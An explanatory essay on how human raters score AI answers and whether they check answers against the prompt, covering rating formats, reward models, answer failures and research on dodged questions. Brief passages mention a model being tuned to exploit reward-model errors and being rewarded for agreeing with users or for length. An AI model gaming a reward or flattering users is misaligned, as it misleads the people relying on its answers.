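# Whether human raters check that AI answers address the prompt

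## How people rate AI answers

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in answer to a prompt, which is a question or request together with any documents and conditions the person supplies. Companies pay people to score or compare these answers, and also collect judgements from the public. Developers use the results to train models to give the sort of answer that people rated highly. Developers and outside testers also rank finished models by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. For both purposes, a rating should measure how well an answer responds to its prompt. If a rater doesn't notice that an answer is off-topic or skips half of the request, the rating will be inaccurate.

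The rating task can be very small. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on training models with human feedback, gives an example in *Lecture 8* of his course. In February 2025, he sent two models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One of the poems describes a goldfish in a small round bowl who expects new joys every day. The rater sees the prompt and both poems, and has to decide which poem is better.

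### The formats

Raters usually mark how much better one answer is than the other, rather than just picking a winner. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a five-point scale as the most common format: A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which left no midpoint for a tie. Before training, Anthropic and others reduced each mark to a record of which answer won, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred.

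Ranking applies the same judgement to more answers. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 preference pairs and nine give 36. This saves a lot of rating time, but misreading one prompt can damage up to 36 labels.

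A rater can also score one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or with a thumbs up or down. Developers can turn numerical scores into preference pairs by matching the top-scoring answer to a prompt with one that scored lower.

Developers can also split the judgement up by giving raters a rubric, a list of separate criteria to mark one by one, often written for a single prompt. Lambert prints one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, each from a different culture and period. The first lines of the rubric repeat the curator's requirements: exactly five artifacts, different cultures and periods, and a description of each one's significance. Later lines cover clear organisation, engaging language and consistent formatting, which would suit nearly any prompt. Anyone who marks the first few lines honestly is checking the answer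 against the prompt, even if they haven't read the prompt, whereas a rater making a single overall choice gets no reminder of its requirements.

The extra structure takes time and does not always improve accuracy. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers 30 legal tasks, with answers from Claude Opus 4.6 at three levels of quality. The researchers set the level by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. Each lawyer compared answers in pairs on some tasks and scored them against an expert-written rubric on others. A pairwise choice took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

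The quick choice's apparent success may partly reflect length, since the better answers also tended to be longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues had returning lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which the researchers had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Longer legal work may also be better, since lawyers value attention to edge cases. Still, anyone can judge length without reading the prompt, and even experts may have based a good part of their choice on it.

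### The raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Larger operations now buy ratings in bulk. Lambert describes a fairly small contract that costs about half a million dollars and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. He expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality.

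Paid workers often judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, so contractors had to work out what a stranger wanted before judging whether the answer provided it. In Anthropic's early interface, by contrast, workers talked with the model themselves and chose between two possible replies to their own messages.

Experts rate answers when an ordinary contractor could not tell a good one from a bad one. The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large law firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. The researchers recruited the other 40 through Snorkel AI, another data company.

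Users also rate answers. ChatGPT has shown people two answers to their own question and asked them to pick one. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and can declare a tie. Users know what they meant by their prompts, so they should be the best placed raters to notice when an answer addresses a different question. But Lambert also reports a concern, which he traces to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them. Whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers remains an open question.

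### From one label to a trained model

If a rater in the goldfish example prefers poem A, the developer stores the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected one. The developer then uses many thousands of these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model.

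Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which Lambert derives in the form that reward models use:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, given $x$. The sigmoid function is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and 0 into one half.

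If the reward model gives poem A a score of 1.5 and poem B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. If the model assigned A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs, which generally raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

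If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, because that gap predicts a 73% preference for A. The gap is the same whether the poems are close in quality and careful raters differ in taste, or A is plainly the better answer to the prompt and the 27 raters who chose B liked how it sounded without looking at the prompt.

Raters have no part in the final stage, as the InstructGPT procedure shows. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model that often continued a text instead of doing what the user wanted. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. Next came the rankings, on a set of 33,000 prompts, and the reward model that the researchers trained on them. Finally the language model wrote answers to prompts from a third set, of 31,000, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model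 scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to get higher scores. (A penalty for drifting away from the model of the first stage limited how far this process could exploit the reward model's errors.)

During the final stage, nobody checks whether the answers address their prompts. The reward model's scores replace that check, but they don't necessarily depend on the prompt $x$ just because $x$ appears in the formula.

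### Comparing finished models

The InstructGPT researchers again used raters to test whether the training had worked. They took prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and counted how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

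In these evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues also had raters record two things that the training labels did not include: whether each answer attempted the correct instruction, and whether it kept to explicit constraints such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both, which is some evidence that the rankings carried information about the prompt. But the improvement could also have come from the example answers in the first stage, which had taught the model to follow instructions.

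Arena applies the same idea to many models and a large crowd of visitors. The Bradley–Terry formula can also rank the models, by giving a score to each model instead of each answer. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter checked the answers against the prompt.

### Human ratings in 2026

Developers now use several cheaper substitutes alongside human raters. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended prompts, developers can have a language model, called an LLM judge, choose between two answers or score an answer against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics as sources of reward, and warns that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more, sometimes above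 ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than one cent.

Developers still pay people to compare AI answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the jobs the company gives to outside workers, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that people still have to create the benchmarks and reference labels that LLM judges work with.

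Lambert also suggests as a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from a language model are consistent but biased. This may understate human bias when raters don't check the prompt. If those raters choose at random, their errors roughly cancel out over enough labels. But if they choose the longer or more polished answer, their errors consistently favor such answers, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove that bias.

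### What a label records

Lambert's second example of a goldfish poem shows why it is hard to tell whether raters check answers against the prompt. This time the prompt requires every sentence of the poem to start with the letter g. He prints one poem written to that prompt and another written without the condition, and he also considers the second poem weaker. A rater who prefers the first could therefore be choosing the better poem without checking the condition.

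If two raters see the pair under the full prompt, one may read the prompt, check the first letters and choose the first poem, while the other may choose the same poem because they like it better, without ever looking at the prompt. Both choices produce the same preference pair. The developer will treat each as a judgement about the answer given the prompt, because the $x$ in the formula stands for the prompt, but the recorded label doesn't show whether the rater used the prompt.

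## What it means for an answer to address the prompt

Researchers can test whether raters use the prompt by showing them an answer that looks fine unless they compare it with the prompt. The researchers first have to decide what counts as failing to address the prompt. The question "Which side effects mean I should stop taking ibuprofen?" can illustrate four kinds of failure.

### Four failures on one prompt

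The US Food and Drug Administration's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* has a section headed "Stop use and ask a doctor if". It lists signs of stomach bleeding (feeling faint, vomiting blood, and bloody or black stools), stomach pain that gets worse or lasts, and several other symptoms. A good answer would list much the same symptoms.

An off-topic answer has a different subject, such as how to descale a kettle.

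An answer to a related but different question is harder to notice. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, lists the common side effects as indigestion, nausea, headaches, a rash, dizziness, and diarrhoea or constipation. A model that repeated this list would give a correct and tidy answer to "What are the common side effects of ibuprofen?" But someone with black stools could read it and not learn that they should stop taking ibuprofen.

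An answer can fail to meet a condition only if the prompt contains one. For example, if the asker adds "in no more than 50 words" and the answer gives the right warning signs in 200, it fails to meet the length condition.

A partial answer gives only some of what the asker wanted, for instance only the signs of stomach bleeding. Raters may need outside knowledge to notice what is missing. Another ibuprofen label, reproduced by the online database DrugCentral, lists chest pain, trouble breathing, slurred speech and other signs of heart problems or stroke among the reasons to stop taking the drug. The FDA page's list omits these signs. A rater who checked an answer against the FDA page might accept one that omits chest pain, while a rater with the other label would call it partial.

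One way to tell the failures apart is by what would fix them. A partial answer needs more of the same sort of material. The 200-word answer would be fine if the asker removed the word limit. The list of common side effects can keep its subject but needs different contents. None of the advice about kettles is usable.

Dropping a condition and answering a neighbouring question can overlap. For example, "mean I should stop" is a condition on the side effects, and an answer that ignores it answers a neighbouring question. People often drop conditions when they answer questions. *INSCIT* (2022) examined conversations in which one person looked up information for another, including 100 replies that were relevant to a request but didn't directly answer it. In 70% of those replies, the person relaxed a constraint in the request or offered evidence that no definite answer existed. A workable rule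 is that an answer drops a condition if it gives the kind of information requested but breaks a limit on it, and answers a neighbouring question if it gives another kind of information.

### Relevance, truth, completeness and style

The best-known account of relevance in conversation is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice saw conversation as largely cooperative and held that each contribution should suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He sorted the more specific requirements, which he called maxims, into four categories. Quantity concerns giving as much information as the purpose requires, Quality concerns truth, and Manner concerns being clear, brief and orderly. The fourth category, Relation, contains a single maxim, "Be relevant."

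Grice illustrated this maxim with an example about baking. Someone mixing ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later. The book is like an off-topic answer, while the cloth is more like an answer to a related question, since it has to do with baking but isn't needed yet.

The four categories help to separate relevance from an answer's other merits, of which truth is the easiest to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists would count "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" as an answer, although the President was Jimmy Carter. They would not count "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978", although it is true. Likewise, "No side effect is a reason to stop taking ibuprofen"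 addresses the question, although it is false and dangerous, while the NHS list of common side effects is true but doesn't address it.

Completeness is harder to separate from relevance. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, defined a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question." Partial and padded answers both fail this definition. Grice wondered whether he needed a separate maxim against excess information, because being relevant might already rule it out. Rating instructions can blur the same distinction. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters to mark ten types of error. Their relevance error covered both going off topic and including irrelevant information, so raters could mark it whether an answer missed the question or answered it and added irrelevant material.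 None of the ten types covered missing content.

Style usually doesn't affect whether an answer addresses the prompt. An answer to the ibuprofen question has to list the right warning signs, but it can list them clumsily. A prompt can also make style a requirement, as the 50-word limit does. Hosking and his co-authors put answers that break a prompt's format or length requirements in a separate category, formatting errors.

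These distinctions don't settle every case. Grice admitted that his short maxim concealed questions he found "exceedingly difficult", such as what kinds of relevance there are and how people can legitimately change the subject. The encyclopedia entry concludes that there is no single everyday notion of an answer for theorists to capture.

### Literal and intent readings

Raters can judge an answer against the words of the prompt (a literal reading) or against what the asker probably wanted (an intent reading). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?" "Yes" is a full answer on a literal reading, but on an intent reading the person should close the door. Hardly anyone would defend "Yes", and some rating projects explicitly adopt the intent reading. *IndoPref* (2025), a set of preference pairs in Indonesian, defines relevance as how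 well an answer addresses the intent of the prompt. But raters can only guess at intent, and careful raters may guess differently.

Suppose someone writes, "I've had black stools since Tuesday. Is that a common side effect of ibuprofen?" A rater who reads the question literally would accept "No, it isn't one of the common ones." A rater who considers the asker's intent would reject that answer, because the asker may be bleeding internally and needs to be told to get help, even without having asked for advice. Most raters would probably reject it too, because the danger is so great. When the stakes are lower, some raters will welcome unrequested advice and others will find it irrelevant.

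A prompt can also rest on a false premise. "How many days after taking paracetamol must I wait before taking ibuprofen?" assumes that a wait is necessary, but according to the NHS, adults can take the two at the same time if they need to. An answer that explains this gives no number of days. Philosophers call it a corrective answer, and most don't count it as a direct one, so a strictly literal rater could mark it as a failure. Judged by the asker's intent, it is the best answer available, because they want to know when they can take ibuprofen. A rater who doesn't know that the premise is false may prefer an answer that confidently gives a number, such as "two days".

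Some prompts have more than one meaning. "What is a transformer?" could refer to an electrical device or to the type of neural network behind most language models. Either explanation addresses the prompt under a literal reading, but under an intent reading only the one the asker meant does, and the prompt doesn't show which one that is. An electrician and a programmer could both read the prompt carefully and choose different answers.

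A refusal, such as "I can't give medical advice", stays on the subject but supplies none of the information requested. Grice treated this as a separate case, in which a speaker opts out of cooperating and makes that plain. A refusal never answers the question on a literal reading, and it also fails on an intent reading when the request is reasonable, as the ibuprofen question is. If the request is dangerous, a rater may think refusing is right, whether or not it counts as an answer.

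Raters may also mark a refusal as other kinds of error. When Hosking and colleagues told models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and raters reported more relevance and formatting errors as a result, even though refusal had its own category. A rise in relevance errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more answers were off topic.

Clarifying questions cause a similar problem. If someone asks "What is the best team in the league?", the reply "Which league?" contains no answer, so it fails under a literal reading. Under an intent reading, it may rate better than a guess, because the asker will get a useful answer one turn later. Raters normally see only one turn. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) argues that this can lead them to favour complete but presumptuous answers. It proposes having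 raters reply to the clarifying question and see how the model responds.

Whether a clarifying question is justified depends on what the prompt lacks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tells the people checking its test conversations to treat a task as answerable once the user has stated all the essential constraints, even if optional details are missing. By this rule, asking "Which league?" is justified, but asking about the user's favourite player is not. The researchers had marked in advance which constraints were essential, whereas raters looking at an ordinary prompt have to decide that for themselves.

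### Prompts that leave something out

Many prompts leave out something a rater would need. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 3,580 prompts sampled from five collections that researchers use to test language models. It labelled about 18% as missing essential information, 19% as subjective and 2% as ambiguous, with some prompts getting several labels. It also labelled 76% as open-ended, which means only that many detailed answers would be valid.

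The researchers then tested whether supplying the missing context changed raters' judgements. They supplied it as follow-up questions with answers. For the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question was "Do you have hypertension?", answered "Yes." Language models wrote these exchanges for 1,881 prompts that three models agreed were underspecified. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

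For the main experiment, Malaviya and colleagues hired raters through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The raters compared answers from three pairs of models under three arrangements: nobody had the context, only the raters had it, or both the models and the raters had it. For each pair and arrangement, three raters judged each of 100 examples, which produced 2,700 ratings in total. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of raters who gave the majority judgement.

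| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in every row, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The percentages also overstate agreement, because two out of three raters often agree by chance. Three raters who flipped coins between two answers would score 75% on this measure, and three who chose at random among A, B and a tie would score 63%. So even with context, the raters may have agreed little more than they would by chance.

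The design makes it hard to attribute the higher agreement to context alone. Raters with context had to check whether each answer satisfied each follow-up item before giving an overall preference, while raters without context gave only the preference. The checklist could have raised agreement by making people read more closely. It could also explain why raters with context gave fewer reasons based on surface features such as style, tone and length. (The researchers report drops of 5 to 7 percentage points across people and LLM judges.) People who have just checked answers against a list of requirements are likely to mention those requirements when they explain their choice.

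The changes in which model won also need careful interpretation. Without context, raters preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and giving context to the raters alone barely changed this, at 51% to 41%. When the models had the context too, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But they were then judging new answers, so the reversal doesn't show that they had misjudged the earlier ones. GPT-4o may have made better use of the context. Context affected LLM judges more than human raters. Giving it to the judges alone reversed their preference on this pair and raised their agreement by 8 to 11 points on all three pairs.

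If people fill gaps in a prompt differently, those gaps should cause some of their disagreements about answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large sets of preference pairs where several people had judged each pair. Three of the researchers read 50 disagreements from each set and tagged the likely causes, which included an underspecified prompt in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases. One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer described itself as a robust server and the other imitated the server's command line, both of which are defensible readings of "pretend".

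Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rating errors. But they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the raters. When two careful people could judge a pair of answers differently, their labels would look like those of a careless person judging at random. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when there are several legitimate ways to judge an answer, raters construct a judgement from whichever aspect stands out most. Such raters may be somewhere between careful and careless, having read the prompt without settling on a particular reading of it.

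### Failures that can test raters

A fair test of whether raters check the prompt needs an answer that fails to address both what the prompt literally says and what its writer meant. Otherwise, a rater who accepts the answer may have read the prompt differently from the researcher.

Off-topic answers almost always meet this requirement. They are also the easiest to catch, so rejecting the advice about kettles shows only that a rater glanced at the prompt.

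An answer to a neighbouring question is a harder test, but it can be just as clear whether it addresses the prompt if the prompt states what the asker wants. In the ibuprofen example, a rater needs no medical training to see that a list of common side effects doesn't identify which ones are a reason to stop. The researcher still has to check the facts. The FDA list ends with "any new symptoms appear", which, taken literally, would cover a rash or a headache, so a well-informed rater could use it to defend the list of common side effects. A better test would pair that list with an answer that clearly states when to stop.

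It is clear whether an answer dropped a condition when anyone can check the condition by looking or counting. Lambert's requirement that every sentence start with the letter g is one example. A 50-word limit is another if the answer exceeds it by a wide margin, though some raters would forgive 52 words. A condition such as "make it engaging" depends too much on taste to be judged this clearly.

A partial answer can test whether raters check that the prompt was addressed only if the prompt names the parts. If someone asks which side effects mean they should stop taking a drug and whom they should call, any attentive rater can see when an answer ignores the second request. If the prompt asks only for the side effects, a rater who accepts an incomplete list may have read the prompt carefully but not known what was missing.

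Ambiguous prompts, false premises, refusals, clarifying questions and unstated needs are poor material for testing whether raters check that an answer addresses the prompt. They can reveal how raters interpret a prompt, but a rater who has read every word may still disagree with the researcher about whether the answer addresses it.

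## Why people miss an answer to a different question

People tend to assume that anyone would notice an irrelevant reply. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry*, researchers asked 20 college students and professors to imagine someone who, mid-conversation, starts talking as if to somebody else. All 20 thought the other person in the conversation would notice.

Answering a similar question instead of the one asked is a subtler failure. The most direct evidence that people miss it comes from research on political debate. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) ran four experiments on what happens when a speaker dodges a question this way. The participants listened to speakers and did not rate AI answers, so the results apply to raters only indirectly.

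### One answer to three questions

All four experiments used the same mock debate. The first speaker answers a question about education. The moderator then asks the second speaker about health care or, in some versions, asks "What are your main concerns about the rising drug problem in America?" The second speaker gives the same answer in every version, beginning "I am glad you asked me about this" and then discussing the cost of care and insurance without mentioning drugs. Any difference in how listeners respond must therefore come from the question.

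Afterwards, listeners chose which of four topics the moderator had asked the second speaker about: education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Rogers and Norton had earlier asked 48 other people to read only the answer and pick the question it fitted best, and 94% picked health care.

In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute video of the debate online. Among those with no particular goal, 88% identified the health care question but only 39% identified the drug question. Among those told to attend to how they felt about the speakers, the figures were 78% and 25%. Among those told to attend to whether the speakers answered the questions, 69% identified the drug question, so almost a third got it wrong even though they knew what to look for.

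Across the three groups, 40% of the people who heard the drug question said that the moderator had asked about health care, which accounted for most of the mistakes. Many of them had probably forgotten the question and sensibly inferred it from the answer. The same inference gives the right result after the health care question, so the 88% probably also includes people who had forgotten the question. The gap between 88% and 39% may therefore partly reflect ordinary forgetting, which shows up only when the answer doesn't match the question.

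Study 2 suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation. In it, 243 people in a computer lab heard an audio version, and for some of them the moderator asked about the War on Terror. Listeners identified the health care question 82% of the time, the drug question 54% and the War on Terror question 70%. If people forgot questions at a fixed rate, the drug and War on Terror figures should be about the same. A separate group had rated the drug problem 4.90 out of 7 for similarity to health care, and the War on Terror 2.98. Rogers and Norton conclude that listeners notice a mismatch when it is large enough. But the War on Terror may just be more memorable. No listener heard that question followed by a matching answer, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

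### Remembering the question and marking the speaker down

The listeners in Study 2 also rated how much they liked and trusted the second speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed. On a scale from 1 to 6, he averaged 3.46 after the health care question, 3.28 after the similar question about drugs and 2.75 after the more remote question about the War on Terror. The remote question lowered his rating, but the difference between the other two was not statistically significant.

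Rogers and Norton count a dodge as detected when a listener can identify the question that was asked. After the War on Terror question, listeners who could do this rated the speaker lower, with a correlation of −0.49 between identifying the question and rating the speaker well. After the drug question, the correlation was 0.08. People who knew that the moderator had asked about drugs rated the speaker about as highly as people who thought he had asked about health care, although with 87 listeners, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

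Some listeners may have remembered the question without comparing the answer with it, while others may have compared the two and decided that the answer was close enough. Charli Morris, a trial consultant who responded to the research in The Jury Expert, a publication on trial practice, objected that questions about big, abstract subjects such as drug use are so subjective that they invite dodging. A generous listener could reason that people who can't afford care can't afford addiction treatment either. The 94% result doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that the answer fits health care best. People could still consider it a tolerable answer about drugs.

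In Study 3, 275 people watched one of three videos. Two were the health care and drug versions from Study 1. In the third, the speaker answered the health care question in the same words but with pauses and plenty of "um" and "uh". Listeners rated him higher when he answered a similar question fluently (3.24 on average) than when he answered the right question haltingly (2.78). He averaged 3.31 when he answered the right question fluently. These ratings measure opinions of the speaker, though, and listeners might have ranked the answers differently if Rogers and Norton had asked how useful each one was.

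In the same study, 67% of listeners identified the drug question, compared with 39% of the no-goal group in Study 1, who had watched the same video. The effect went in the same direction in all four studies, but its size varied a lot.

Study 4 tested a remedy by showing half of its 288 viewers the text of each question on screen while the speaker answered. This raised the share who identified the drug question from 39% to 88%, close to the 95% for the health care question with its text on screen. The text was gone by the time viewers had to name the question, so they couldn't read it off. But seeing it throughout the answer also gave them longer to memorise it. Rogers and Norton report no ratings of the speaker for this study. Given the near-zero correlation in Study 2, it is unclear whether viewers who could see the drug question would have rated the speaker lower for ignoring it.

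### Assumed relevance and a competing goal

Rogers and Norton start their explanation with Grice's maxim "Be relevant." Listeners expect speakers to follow it, so they give an answer the benefit of the doubt unless it strays too far from the question. Checking relevance also takes attention, which is limited. In a 1999 experiment, people who were counting the passes between basketball players often failed to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Rogers and Norton think that listeners to a debate are similarly occupied with deciding whether they like and trust the speaker, which people start doing automatically when they meet someone new.

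Part of the evidence for this competing goal is that the no-goal group in Study 1 did about as badly as the group attending to its feelings about the speakers. Rogers and Norton infer from this that people judge speakers socially by default. This support is weak because the two groups scored 39% and 25%, and with only about 50 people in each, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they were doing the same thing.

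The jump to 69% in the third group is better evidence that attention matters, but it has another possible cause. The researchers told this group in advance that they would be tested on what the moderator had asked. People expecting a test will try harder to remember the questions, whether or not they are checking answers for relevance. Rogers and Norton say that their proposed causal pathway needs more research, and they suggest that a dodge might even alter a listener's memory of the question.

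People who had voted in the 2008 presidential election were as likely as non-voters to misidentify the question, so being interested in politics apparently didn't help much.

### The Moses illusion

Readers miss mismatches too, even though they can go back over a question and listeners can't. The standard demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

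Erickson and Mattson first reported this Moses illusion in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their findings. People gave the expected answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though they had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Names similar to the correct one fooled people more often, and the illusion disappeared when the researchers replaced Moses with Nixon. The debate studies show a similar pattern, in that people missed the mismatch more often when it involved the drug problem than when it involved the War on Terror.

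Speckmann and Unkelbach then tested whether readers do better with a constant reminder that a question may be faulty. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. Every question included the option "can't say", which was the correct choice for the faulty ones. For 49% of the faulty questions, the students still chose the answer that would have been correct without the error.

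The next experiment tested 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These participants were more like the crowd workers who do paid rating online. They made the same mistake on 52.6% of the faulty questions. At the end, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked them directly for each correct name or detail, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. On questions where a worker knew the right answer, the error rate was still 52%, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors.

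Money made little difference. In two further experiments with 613 students in total, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.78 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.92 for students who had no money at stake. The students playing for money didn't give more correct answers. They chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, so they seem to have been more cautious rather than better at detecting the faults.

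Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an older explanation called partial matching, in which a reader compares a question with what they remember and accepts it once enough of it fits. The animals, the pairs and the Ark all fit the story, and Moses is a biblical figure, so the reader accepts the question. Speckmann and Unkelbach reject the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the researcher meant.

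Partial matching could also account for much of what happened in the debates. An answer about health care overlaps enough with a question about drugs for listeners to accept it, but not with a question about terrorism. Listeners would not need to be judging the speaker. They might not need to trust him to be relevant either, since Speckmann and Unkelbach's readers kept making mistakes when every item offered "can't say" as a choice. But a reader of the Moses question has to compare it with something learned years ago, whereas someone checking an answer against a prompt has both texts available.

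### Later studies of dodging

There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication of Rogers and Norton's four studies. The closest later work is by David Clementson, a communication researcher, who made videos of a reporter interviewing an actor playing a politician. In some versions, the politician dodged one question by switching topics or giving a curt "no comment". Fradera (2017) reports in *Politicians* that both kinds of dodge made the politician seem less trustworthy to 200 students and to 200 older adults. The finding about switching topics limits how far the earlier result generalises. It doesn't contradict that result, since Rogers and Norton also found a penalty when the speaker's answer was remote from the question.

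A later experiment suggests that people may hold doubts that they don't volunteer. Clementson and Xie (2022), in *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection*, showed 294 American voters an interview in which a presidential candidate was either honest or deceptive. When the voters listed their thoughts, most did not mention deception. They did report distrust and suspicion when they filled in scales about it. The voters may already have had these doubts, or the scales may have created some by raising the subject.

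People who look for dodges can also make the opposite mistake and accuse someone who did answer the question. Clementson also examined how presidential candidates had answered in debates when someone accused them of evasion. According to Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*, they had talked about an off-topic issue 35% of the time, but had at least touched on the question in every case. Research on the Moses illusion found a related trade-off. When Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed questions in a hard-to-read font, readers caught more of the distorted questions but gave fewer correct answers to the normal ones. Rogers and Norton did not test whether listeners watching for dodges would start accusing speakers who had answered properly.

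### From listeners to raters

The debate studies measured whether people remembered a question, but raters can usually see the prompt, so the studies' percentages can't be used to estimate how often raters miss a mismatch. If forgetting caused most of the errors in the debates, people rating answers to short prompts should make far fewer of them, as Study 4 suggests. If people instead failed to compare the answer with the question, or compared them loosely, a visible prompt would help less. Listeners in Study 2 who knew the question was about drugs rated the speaker just as highly, which is a reason to take this second explanation seriously.

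Raters who compare two answers have another advantage. If one answer to the question about when to stop taking ibuprofen lists the warning signs and the other lists common side effects, the rater may notice the difference and reread the prompt to see which list the user asked for. Rogers and Norton's listeners heard only one answer to each question, so nothing drew their attention to what was missing. Raters would lose this advantage if both answers listed the common side effects.

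Having the job of judging answers should also help raters, but how much probably depends on their instructions. In Study 1, people did best when they were told to check whether speakers answered the questions. A rater who has to say which answer is better overall has no such instruction, and is more like the voters who listed their thoughts about the interview. The rater may have no person to like or distrust, but can still form a general impression from how clear, friendly or knowledgeable an answer sounds. Study 3 suggests that this impression could outweigh relevance when the answer to the right question is clumsier.

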